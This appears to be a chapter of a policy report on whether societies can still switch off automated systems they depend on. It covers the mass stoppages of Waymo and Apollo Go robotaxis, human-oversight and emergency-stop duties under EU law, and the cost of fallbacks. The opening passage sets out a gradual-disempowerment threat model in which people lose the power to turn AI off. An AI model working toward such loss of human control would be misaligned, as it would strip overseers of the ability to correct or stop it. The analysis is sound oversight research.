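*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part in public life. If AI takes over those roles, people may still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions will have less reason to respond to them. Losses of influence in one area add to losses in others, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. On this account, people could lose the influence to switch AI off as well as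 the skill to manage without it, and the loss could become permanent even if no AI system seizes power.

The AccComp case doesn't support the part about influence. Its managers switched off a program that their accountants relied on completely, even though the accountants objected. The managers had enough power to do this, but they didn't understand what would follow. However, the software belonged to one department, and the accountants who wanted to keep it were junior to the managers. A government that tried to switch off the systems behind its largest companies would face much stronger opposition.

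Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the gradual loss of influence would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. People could then use their own AI systems to look after their interests and warn them about the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This is a serious objection to the claim that the loss would be permanent, but it is less help to a society that wants to switch the systems off because it no longer trusts them, since it could not trust their advice either. A warning may also change little if each firm would lose money by acting on it alone.

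Others argue that people who hand one task to AI will get better at something else, as they did after calculators arrived. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of their model. Moving the freed time to the second skill raised total capability slightly, but only while AI was good at the first skill and poor at the second. When AI was good at both, both human skills declined. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and it doesn't show when, or whether, AI will become so good at everything that people have no other skill to turn to.

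Dependence on a technology is also not always a reason to avoid it. No modern city could cope without electricity for a year, yet few people think that cities should keep a fifth of their streets lit by gas. Cities tolerate the dependence because they have many power stations and can shut down any one of them. Similarly, a country with several independently built AI systems could switch off one it distrusted and let the others take over, without anyone having to relearn how to do the work by hand. That would not help if all the systems shared a flaw, as the three flight computers on the Qantas A330 did, or if the country wanted to stop using AI altogether.

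The argument is therefore most convincing for particular functions where every provider uses the same AI system and the people who used to do the work have left. Payments or tax collection could reach that state long before a whole society did. A government could test for this by having one tax office work without AI for a week, while enough experienced staff remain elsewhere to correct the office's mistakes.

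## Driverless taxis: when a whole fleet stops at once

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. All the cars in a fleet run the same software and rely on the same remote staff, so one problem can stop many of them at once. This happened twice within four months. On 20 December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped across San Francisco during a power cut. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan in central China. The loss of AccComp's software affected its accountants and their clients, but the stopped cars also obstructed people who had never chosen to use them, including ambulance crews.

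### What happens when a car cannot proceed

A driverless car that cannot find a safe way forward usually stops and requests *remote assistance*. An employee looks at the situation and answers the car's query or suggests a route, and the car then drives itself. This lets a few people support a large fleet. But it requires a working connection and an available employee, and it may not help if the fault is in the car.

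If assistance fails, someone has to move the car. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes what firefighters do. They try to direct the car with hand signals. If that doesn't work, they talk to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company's staff can't move it remotely, they can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Otherwise the car waits for the company's roadside crew or a tow truck.

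### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, so the cars waited where they were. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

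The table combines the city's records with a filing that Waymo (2026) made to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
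| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that has blocked a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time |

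Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without help. One car could stop several times, so some reports of the outage were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars were stranded. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been about one stop for every four crossings. Most crossings therefore went well, but the failures came close together, on streets that were already congested.

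The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA believes its counts are too low because staff were too busy to record everything, but it accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

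Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the streets. The cars already out still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot, often through more dark intersections. Suspending it in the early afternoon would have cost Waymo little except fares. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in those first hours. It could not have known how long the power would be off, but it knew by 3 p.m. that its own buildings were affected.

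The San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor phoned a Waymo executive and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", rather than ordering the fleet off the streets. State agencies hold most of the power to regulate robotaxis, even though city ambulances get stuck behind them.

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and agreed that the city relied too much on emergency crews to move Waymo's cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. But Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. It has also claimed that its routine reports on stoppages are confidential, so the city cannot check whether cars tend to stop near fire stations or on ambulance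 routes.

### How the queue grows

A company that hires enough assistants for ordinary days may have too few when many cars need help at once. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours, and an assistant takes one minute to answer each request. The company receives 100 requests an hour, which is 100 minutes of work, so it needs about two assistants. If the traffic lights fail and each car sends a request every five minutes, the company receives 12,000 requests an hour, which is 200 hours of work, so it needs 200 assistants.

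With fewer than 200 assistants, a queue forms, but its length is limited because waiting cars send no new requests. Suppose a car drives for four minutes between one answer and its next request. With *c* assistants, the company can answer *c* requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer every 1,000 / *c* minutes on average. The car drives for four of those minutes and stands still for the rest.

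| Assistants on duty | Minutes from one answer to the next | Minutes standing still | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 600 |
| 20 | 50 | 46 | 920 |

With 20 assistants, ten times the number needed on an ordinary day, more than nine in ten cars are standing still. With 200, a fifth of the fleet is still waiting for an answer at any moment. Reducing the number of requests works much better than adding assistants. If the cars could cross nine out of ten dark signals without confirmation, each would drive for about 40 minutes between requests. The company would then need about 24 assistants, and only about 24 cars would be standing still.

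The real surge was milder, since Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two long stops each in 11 hours. In LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, a Waymo spokesperson suggested that poor mobile reception also delayed some answers. More assistants would not have fixed that problem. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators, some in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars across the United States, or roughly one for every 43 cars. But SFCTA lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details Waymo would not disclose, so it is unclear how many operators were on duty during the blackout.

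### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

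One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a car that stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that nobody answered his calls to customer service. About half an hour later, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes another passenger, whose car displayed a message saying that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button. An employee answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and told the passenger to get out without waiting for the staff.

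Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. By September 2026, Baidu had not published the cause or explained what it had changed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thinks the cars probably lost contact with Baidu's central system and that their driving software was sound. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily suggests that an unexpected fault triggered a safety check, which halted the cars as designed. Both explanations could be true, because a lost connection might trigger the same safety check in every car at once. But they come from outsiders, and the strongest support for them is the information about the network that passengers got from Baidu's cars and staff.

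If Zhu is right, more assistants would not have helped much, because the cars could not have reached them. In San Francisco, most cars could still reach an assistant but had to wait.

### When stopping endangers others

Designers program driverless cars to stop when the software is uncertain, because a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over. But stopping on a road is safe only where other people can avoid the car. A car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road is an obstacle to everyone behind it. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, but videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars. Passengers had to choose between staying in a car that might be hit and walking across moving traffic.

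A stopped taxi may also do more harm when others have stopped too. An ambulance can take the next street if one taxi blocks a junction, but it may have no clear route if 50 taxis block 50 junctions. A car's own cameras can't show blockages elsewhere, so someone has to watch the whole fleet. Waymo says it has since installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals, which should let staff respond earlier.

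Planners worry more about earthquakes than power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled cars could block rescuers. An earthquake may cut power and mobile networks just as thousands of people need help. SFMTA cites the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake and wants companies to plan how they would clear evacuation routes.

A car that has lost its connection should ideally pull over instead of stopping in its lane, as Zhu argues. Lu's car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, which suggests that it could still steer and detect the road. But pulling over isn't always possible. If the sensors or driving software are faulty, crossing two lanes to reach the roadside may itself cause a crash. Designers therefore have to distinguish a lost connection, after which a car should be able to reach the roadside alone,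 from a loss of the ability to drive.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect in San Francisco | Effect in Wuhan, if the connection failed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the cars decide more for themselves | Far fewer requests | Cars could pull over unaided | Nobody checks a bad decision |
| Keep reserve assistants | Shorter waits | Little or none | Idle staff on ordinary days |
| Give police and firefighters controls | Clears individual cars | Clears individual cars | Takes crews away from emergencies |
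| Limit the fleet's size | Fewer blocked streets | Fewer blocked streets | Fewer rides |

Waymo has mainly chosen to let its cars proceed more often without human confirmation. Staff can now mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The queueing example supports this choice, but the confirmations were there for safety. A car that enters a dark junction at the wrong moment could kill someone, while one that waits usually causes only a delay. Waymo cites the 7,000 crossings as evidence that its cars can handle dark junctions. But human assistants had approved some of those crossings, so the total doesn't show how well the cars would have done alone.

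Waymo told the hearing that it could add assistants as demand rose, but it would not say how many it had added. In its filing, it opposed any fixed response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and the cars improve. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, adopted rules in April 2026 that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules should prevent waits like the 53 minutes a dispatcher spent on hold, but the person who answers may still be unable to move the car, which San Francisco's fire department says sometimes happens.

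California's rules also give emergency crews more direct control. Local officials can send companies an electronic order to keep cars out of an emergency zone. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager could not promise to connect the fire department's similar warnings to the company's software. Companies must give crews access to a manual override, meet standards for remote staff and report more about immobilized cars, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Their plans must include instructions for crews on removing a car from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

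These powers work better for a fire in one street than for a stoppage across a city. An electronic order can't reach a car that has lost its connection. A manual override works without a connection, but a crew that takes five minutes per car would need more than eight hours to move 100 cars. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, so a notice won't clear a blocked road, though it may improve the company's later behaviour.

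Regulators can control the size of a fleet before anything goes wrong. California's DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, according to CDLLife. Missy Cummings of George Mason University and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who both study the safety of automated vehicles, want companies to obtain further permits as their fleets grow, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). San Francisco wants emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The city has found that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit, which is a good reason to set such conditions before a fleet expands.

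The blackout was unusually large, but the city had already dealt with stopped driverless cars and a failing Waymo hotline. That makes it hard to accept what Waymo told the commission, that the blackout was a "novel challenge" and raised no safety issue that needed new rules. Before Waymo won approval for its commercial service in August 2023, city officials had documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped and obstructed traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

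### Cars without a steering wheel

A firefighter can drive a Waymo car away because it is a converted ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals. Some newer robotaxis have neither. Amazon's Zoox builds one, and Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which went into production in April 2026, normally has no manual controls, according to SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026).

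US federal rules on how manufacturers build cars assume that a car has a driver. On 30 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted Zoox the first exemption for commercial robotaxis. It covers parts of eight safety standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA can allow Zoox to do more as the company's technology matures, and Zoox still needs permits from each state. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the limit on vehicle numbers as 2,500 a year for two years, while Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, gives it as up to 2,500 over the two years.

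In June, NHTSA also proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars built without manual controls. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances, and an onboard system would have to control the brakes, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One safety argument for the change is that a passenger could press a pedal by accident or as a prank while the car is driving itself. The United States has no national standard for how well a driverless car must drive, but NHTSA has begun a three-year project to collect data for one.

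Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told CNBC that it makes no sense to require manual controls in a car that no human will ever drive. In the same interview he urged companies to stop blocking emergency crews and warned that moving cars by remote control has its own dangers. DeMattia, in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, replies that a steering wheel would solve the problem. This is a fair point, because people sometimes have to drive these cars, if only for 20 metres, but they don't need a full set of controls to do it. A hand controller that a firefighter plugs in, or a release that lets a crew push the car aside, could be enough at walking pace. A car without a wheel would need something like this to meet California's override requirement.

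A company that removes the steering wheels from its cars can no longer put safety drivers in them. When Apollo Go cars began to reappear in Wuhan in July 2026, some had safety drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A fleet without manual controls would have to stay off the road until its software could drive safely without a human.

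### Whether a city can still do without the fleet

After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese regulators suspended new permits for highly automated cars. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported in April that companies could not add robotaxis, start tests or expand to another city. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan also stopped, but rival companies kept running their existing fleets elsewhere. The authorities mostly blocked expansion, which disrupts the public much less than withdrawing a service people already use.

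The freeze lasted until regulators finished a safety review in late June, after which some cities gradually began issuing permits again. In July, the government was still drafting national safety rules for highly automated driving. By August, people in Wuhan's outer districts could order Apollo Go cars, although some waited a long time without getting one. In October, the carmaker Xpeng won permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Nobody has published the cause of the stoppage, so people outside Baidu and the government cannot judge whether the review dealt with it.

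Wuhan could manage without the robotaxis for four months because they provided so few of its journeys. FintecDaily puts Apollo Go's peak at an average of 20 rides a day per car. At that rate, even 1,000 cars would provide 20,000 rides a day in a city of more than 13 million people. However, Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, a regulator that holds back robotaxis to prevent fleet-wide stoppages may allow more serious injuries.

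Suspending a fleet does more harm as taxi drivers leave the trade. If robotaxis provide a share *r* of all taxi rides and then stop, the remaining drivers must do 1 / (1 − *r*) times their usual work to cover every ride. At 5%, they would have to do about 5% more, which they could manage with slightly longer shifts. At 50% they would have to do twice as much, and at 90% ten times as much. Many passengers would then have no taxi, and the regulator would have to weigh their lost journeys against the risk of leaving a faulty fleet on the road.

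There is little evidence that drivers have left so far, although protests show that people fear job losses. Drivers for Uber and Lyft joined a union rally outside San Francisco's City Hall before the March hearing. In Wuhan, people protested in 2024 over the threat to taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze approvals for several months to calm them. The freeze slowed the fleet's growth, so the protests may have helped to keep human drivers available as a fallback.

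A city could probably rebuild its taxi trade faster than a hospital could train surgeons in open surgery. Many adults drive every day, so new taxi drivers would need cars, licences and insurance more than lessons. Robotaxis with steering wheels could supply some of the cars. Rebuilding would be harder if private cars also became driverless and fewer people learned to drive, but no city is close to that point. A regulator could watch for this by counting active taxi drivers every year and checking, before it approves a larger fleet, whether they could cover the rides if it had to suspend that fleet.

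## European law: the right not to use a system and the duty to provide a stop

California requires robotaxi companies to provide a manual override, but it doesn't require cities to keep enough taxi drivers to replace the fleet. European Union law has a similar gap for a much wider range of machines. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024 deal with people's power to refuse, overrule or stop a machine, but they mostly leave it up to the machine's owner whether anyone could then do the work.

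### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These rules distinguish the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it at work. For a robot, the provider is usually the manufacturer, and the deployer is the factory or hospital that runs it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

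- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider has a duty to make it possible for a worker to refuse to use the system, but this does not give the worker a right to refuse. A pharmacist could not invoke the duty against a manager who ordered her to keep using the system. Her protection comes from the deployer's duty, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

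The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A manufacturer might therefore meet part of its duty by instructing the hospital to have a second person check each result.

An overseer who stops a system only has to recognise that something is wrong, while one who replaces its output also has to know what would be right. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish "trivial monitoring", in which a person can only let a machine continue or halt it, from arrangements in which the person makes the final choice or works with the machine throughout. They criticise Article 14 for taking too simple a view of these arrangements. If only the robot can do the job, overseers may only be able to halt it. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people in this position are especially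 likely to tire, to trust the machine too much or to lack the courage to stop it.

### Which robots the AI Act covers, and when

A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. Most robots would come under Annex I.

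The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A provider that sold one unit of a model by the relevant date can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

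The same law took machinery out of the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that legislators meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on how the new requirements are worded.

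The provisions the Commission must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers may therefore have to make a robot that a competent person can oversee, but the AI Act does not oblige the owner to appoint such a person. National law could impose that duty, since the Machinery Regulation allows member states to protect people who use machines.

AI in a machine counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. That would include a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone reaches in, but not software that only helps the arm work faster.

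Even in Europe, the Machinery Regulation would not cover most of the machines in the earlier cases. It excludes weapons, most aircraft equipment, ordinary motor vehicles and mobile offshore units, and it excludes nuclear machinery if compliance might undermine the safety of the installation. Other rules govern these machines. For example, the Pentagon's directive covers autonomous weapons, and the US offshore regulator's rules cover blowout preventers.

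### The emergency stop

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first published version gave 14 January, a miscalculation that officials corrected within a week.

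Every machine must have an ordinary control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and most must also have an emergency stop. The emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements, such as opening rollers that have caught someone's sleeve. It must work in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine, and manufacturers may not use the button as a substitute for guards and other protection.

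Hand-held and hand-guided machines don't need an emergency stop. Other machines are also exempt if an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. For example, an emergency stop would not halt a slow conveyor any sooner if the ordinary control already stops it at once. In a chemical mixer, stopping the stirrer might not cool a reaction that has begun to overheat.

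This exception is narrow. The manufacturer of the mixer must still provide a safe ordinary stop, perhaps one that cools the contents before the stirrer halts. The exception also depends on whether an emergency stop would reduce the risk, so a manufacturer could not leave out the button merely because the customer would lose money or have no other way to do the work. The law guarantees a means of stopping regardless of these consequences, but does nothing to reduce them.

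### Cutting the power or braking first

The engineering standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop.

| Category | What happens | Suitable as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut at once | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, then lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control and keep their power | No |

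HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communications equipment, notes in its guide to the Machinery Regulation that a separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. A Category 2 stop is unsuitable for an emergency because it leaves the motors powered, and a fault could set them moving again. The regulation permits a similar stop for operational reasons, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

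A machine sometimes stops faster when its motor brakes it than when the power is cut at once. In an invented example, a heavy carriage moves at *v* = 1 metre per second. If it slows at a constant rate *a*, it travels *v*² / 2*a* before it stops. Without power or brakes, friction might slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second, so it would roll for 1 metre. If the motor brakes it at 4 metres per second every second, it stops within 12.5 centimetres.

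The controlled stop needs a working motor and controller, however, and a fault in either may be the reason someone pressed the button. Designers can add a mechanical brake that closes when the power fails, as TEPCO's contractors did on the arm at Fukushima. The regulation also does not allow a stopped machine to drop its load, so a gripper that needs electricity to stay closed may have to keep its power after the arm has lost it.

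### Machines that move or learn

CEN, a European standards body, lists additions to the regulation's sections on travelling, control failures and instructions for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks and farm robots. A person supervising such a machine from a distance must be able to stop it or move it to a safe position. The option to move the machine goes further than a stop button and would help if it had halted across a fire exit.

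Under the general rules, a machine must not become dangerous when it loses power or its network connection, and it must still be able to complete a stop that someone has already ordered. A warehouse truck that froze in a busy aisle whenever the network failed would probably break this rule. The cars that stopped in the middle of Wuhan's ring roads behaved similarly, but the regulation does not cover ordinary cars.

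If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, the manufacturer must keep it within its defined task and space. People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The machine must also record data about its software's safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The data could help investigators after an accident, but it doesn't help an operator while the accident is happening.

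### Whether anyone must keep a fallback

Neither law expressly requires a fallback for the work itself. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest: it allows providers to make a system robust through technical redundancy, which may include backup plans, but it permits other methods too. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer's instructions must explain what to do after an accident or breakdown and how to free a jammed machine safely, but they need not explain how to do the job without the machine.

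A lawyer could argue that Article 14 implicitly requires a fallback, because overseers must be able to oversee the system "effectively" and can hardly do so if stopping it would cause a disaster. Gaube and colleagues' account of oversight would support this reading, since it considers an intervention's downsides when judging whether it is feasible. The deployer's duty to give overseers the "necessary support" might also strengthen the argument.

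The narrower reading is probably right, though. Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system, and a manufacturer cannot hire and train replacement staff for every customer. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and it preserves their duties under other laws. For instance, EU network security rules require many hospitals to plan for business continuity, but they do not specify that staff must be able to do a robot's work by hand.

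If a high-risk system presents a risk, deployers must also inform the relevant parties and suspend its use, according to *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe. An organisation may therefore have to switch off the only machine that can do a job, without having been required to plan for its absence.

### Exit plans in finance

Banks, insurers and other financial firms face stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied across the EU since January 2025 and requires them to prepare for computer failures. A firm that buys in a computing service for a critical or important function must have an exit plan that identifies an alternative and explains how the firm would move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting its business. The firm must document, test and periodically review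 the plan. It also needs continuity plans for sudden failures, because changing suppliers can take months.

DORA doesn't require a human fallback. A bank may replace one company's AI with another's, but the second is an independent backup only if the two systems don't share an underlying model or data centre. DORA also doesn't cover every business that handles money. A bookkeeping firm like AccComp would fall outside it.

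*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) examines the difference between the two approaches. Shelby argues that the AI Act and similar frameworks address whether a system is fit to rely on, while resilience rules address whether the service survives when the system fails. An accurate, fair and well-supervised AI system can still leave a bank helpless if its supplier shuts down.

Shelby sorts AI systems by their importance and how hard they would be to replace. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another in reasonable time, "degradable" if it could fall back on a simpler or manual method, and "irreducible" if it has no workable alternative. He argues that a written fallback protects nobody unless the firm also pays for the staff and practice it requires. The staff who oversee an AI system count as a fallback only if enough of them are available, they can still do the work without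 the system, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", and the firm should treat the system as irreducible, whatever its records show.

In one of his examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre that could take over. The firm can easily do without the assistant until managers see that it works well and cut the call centre's staff. The firm then loses its fallback, even though nobody has changed the assistant or the written plan.

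Shelby also points out that AI can fail without stopping. A credit-scoring model may keep answering on time while its decisions get worse, because the applicants have changed since its developers trained it. A firm that only checks whether the system is running will never activate its fallback. He therefore wants firms to test the system's answers and decide in advance how many errors they will tolerate.

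His framework is a proposal illustrated with invented cases, so it does not show that firms following it recover better. But AccComp supports his main point, because its managers had qualified accountants on staff and discovered only after the switch that those accountants could not do the work.

### A hospital with one robot

Suppose a hospital buys a robot in 2029 to prepare a cancer drug that is dangerous to handle. The robot draws the drug from a vial inside a sealed cabinet, and an AI camera system reads the labels to prevent mix-ups. Three years later the hospital closes the room where pharmacists used to prepare the drug by hand, and the pharmacists leave. Assume the robot legally counts as machinery with a high-risk safety component, and the Commission has carried Article 14 over unchanged.

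One morning the camera system misreads two labels. The robot has 40 doses to prepare that day. Thirty of the patients can safely wait until the next day, but ten cannot.

| Question | Answer under these two laws |
|---|---|
| May the pharmacy manager refuse to use the robot, for one dose or for all of them? | Yes |
| Must the manufacturer make it possible to reject a label reading? | Yes |
| Must the manufacturer provide a safe way to stop the robot in mid-dose? | Yes |
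| Must the manufacturer explain how to free a jam or recover from a breakdown? | Yes |
| Must the manufacturer lend a second robot or send an engineer the same day? | No |
| Must the hospital keep people who can prepare the drug by hand? | No |
| Must it have an agreement with another hospital? | No |

The stop button should halt the arm but leave the gripper and the fan that draws away the vapour running, because the manufacturer has to keep hazardous substances contained. If the button cut all the power, the fan would stop and the arm would halt with its needle in the vial. Staff must also be able to clean and unblock the inside of the machine without entering it. When the manager presses the button, the robot soon reaches a safe state, but ten patients are still at risk.

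Her only option between stopping the robot and trusting it is to have a technician read each label through the cabinet window and reject any reading the robot gets wrong. This would keep the robot working, but only because a person can still read the labels. If the fault were in the pump that measures the dose, nobody could catch it by eye.

If the law treated the robot as a medical device instead, the AI Act would apply to it directly. The hospital would have to appoint trained overseers and might have to suspend the robot once it knew of the risk. Those ten patients would still depend on someone having arranged another source of the drug.

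In Shelby's terms, the robot became irreducible when the last of those pharmacists left. The hospital could have made it degradable again by paying a neighbouring hospital to keep a cabinet free and sending two of its own pharmacists there each month to practise.

### Whether compulsory fallbacks are worth their cost

One objection to requiring fallbacks by law is that most would cost more than they save. They stand idle nearly all the time, and preparing a dangerous drug by hand brings back the exposure that the robot was meant to prevent. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked for a delay to the regulation's cybersecurity requirements, partly because of the burden on small firms. This suggests that manufacturers would also resist a duty to provide fallbacks, although the cost of meeting cybersecurity requirements is a poor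 guide to what a fallback would cost.

A fallback pays for itself if

*F* < *n* × (*S*₀ − *S*₁),

where *F* is its yearly cost, *n* is the number of times a year the hospital needs it, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the costs of stopping the robot without and with the fallback. Suppose that the cabinet and practice cost €60,000 a year, and that they reduce the cost of a stoppage from €500,000 to €100,000. The fallback is worth having if the hospital needs it more than once in about seven years. If it needs it once in 20 years, the fallback saves an average of only €20,000 a year, and the objection is right.

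If three hospitals shared the cabinet, each would pay €20,000 and just break even at one stoppage in 20 years. Sharing works as long as their robots fail at different times. If the robots are the same model, a software fault could stop all three on the same morning, and the cabinet might have room for only one hospital's urgent doses.

Counting breakdowns also undervalues the fallback, because people who have one can stop the machine on suspicion alone and may prevent harm that the breakdown figures don't include. Pharmacists can also avoid exposure during practice by rehearsing most of the steps with coloured water.

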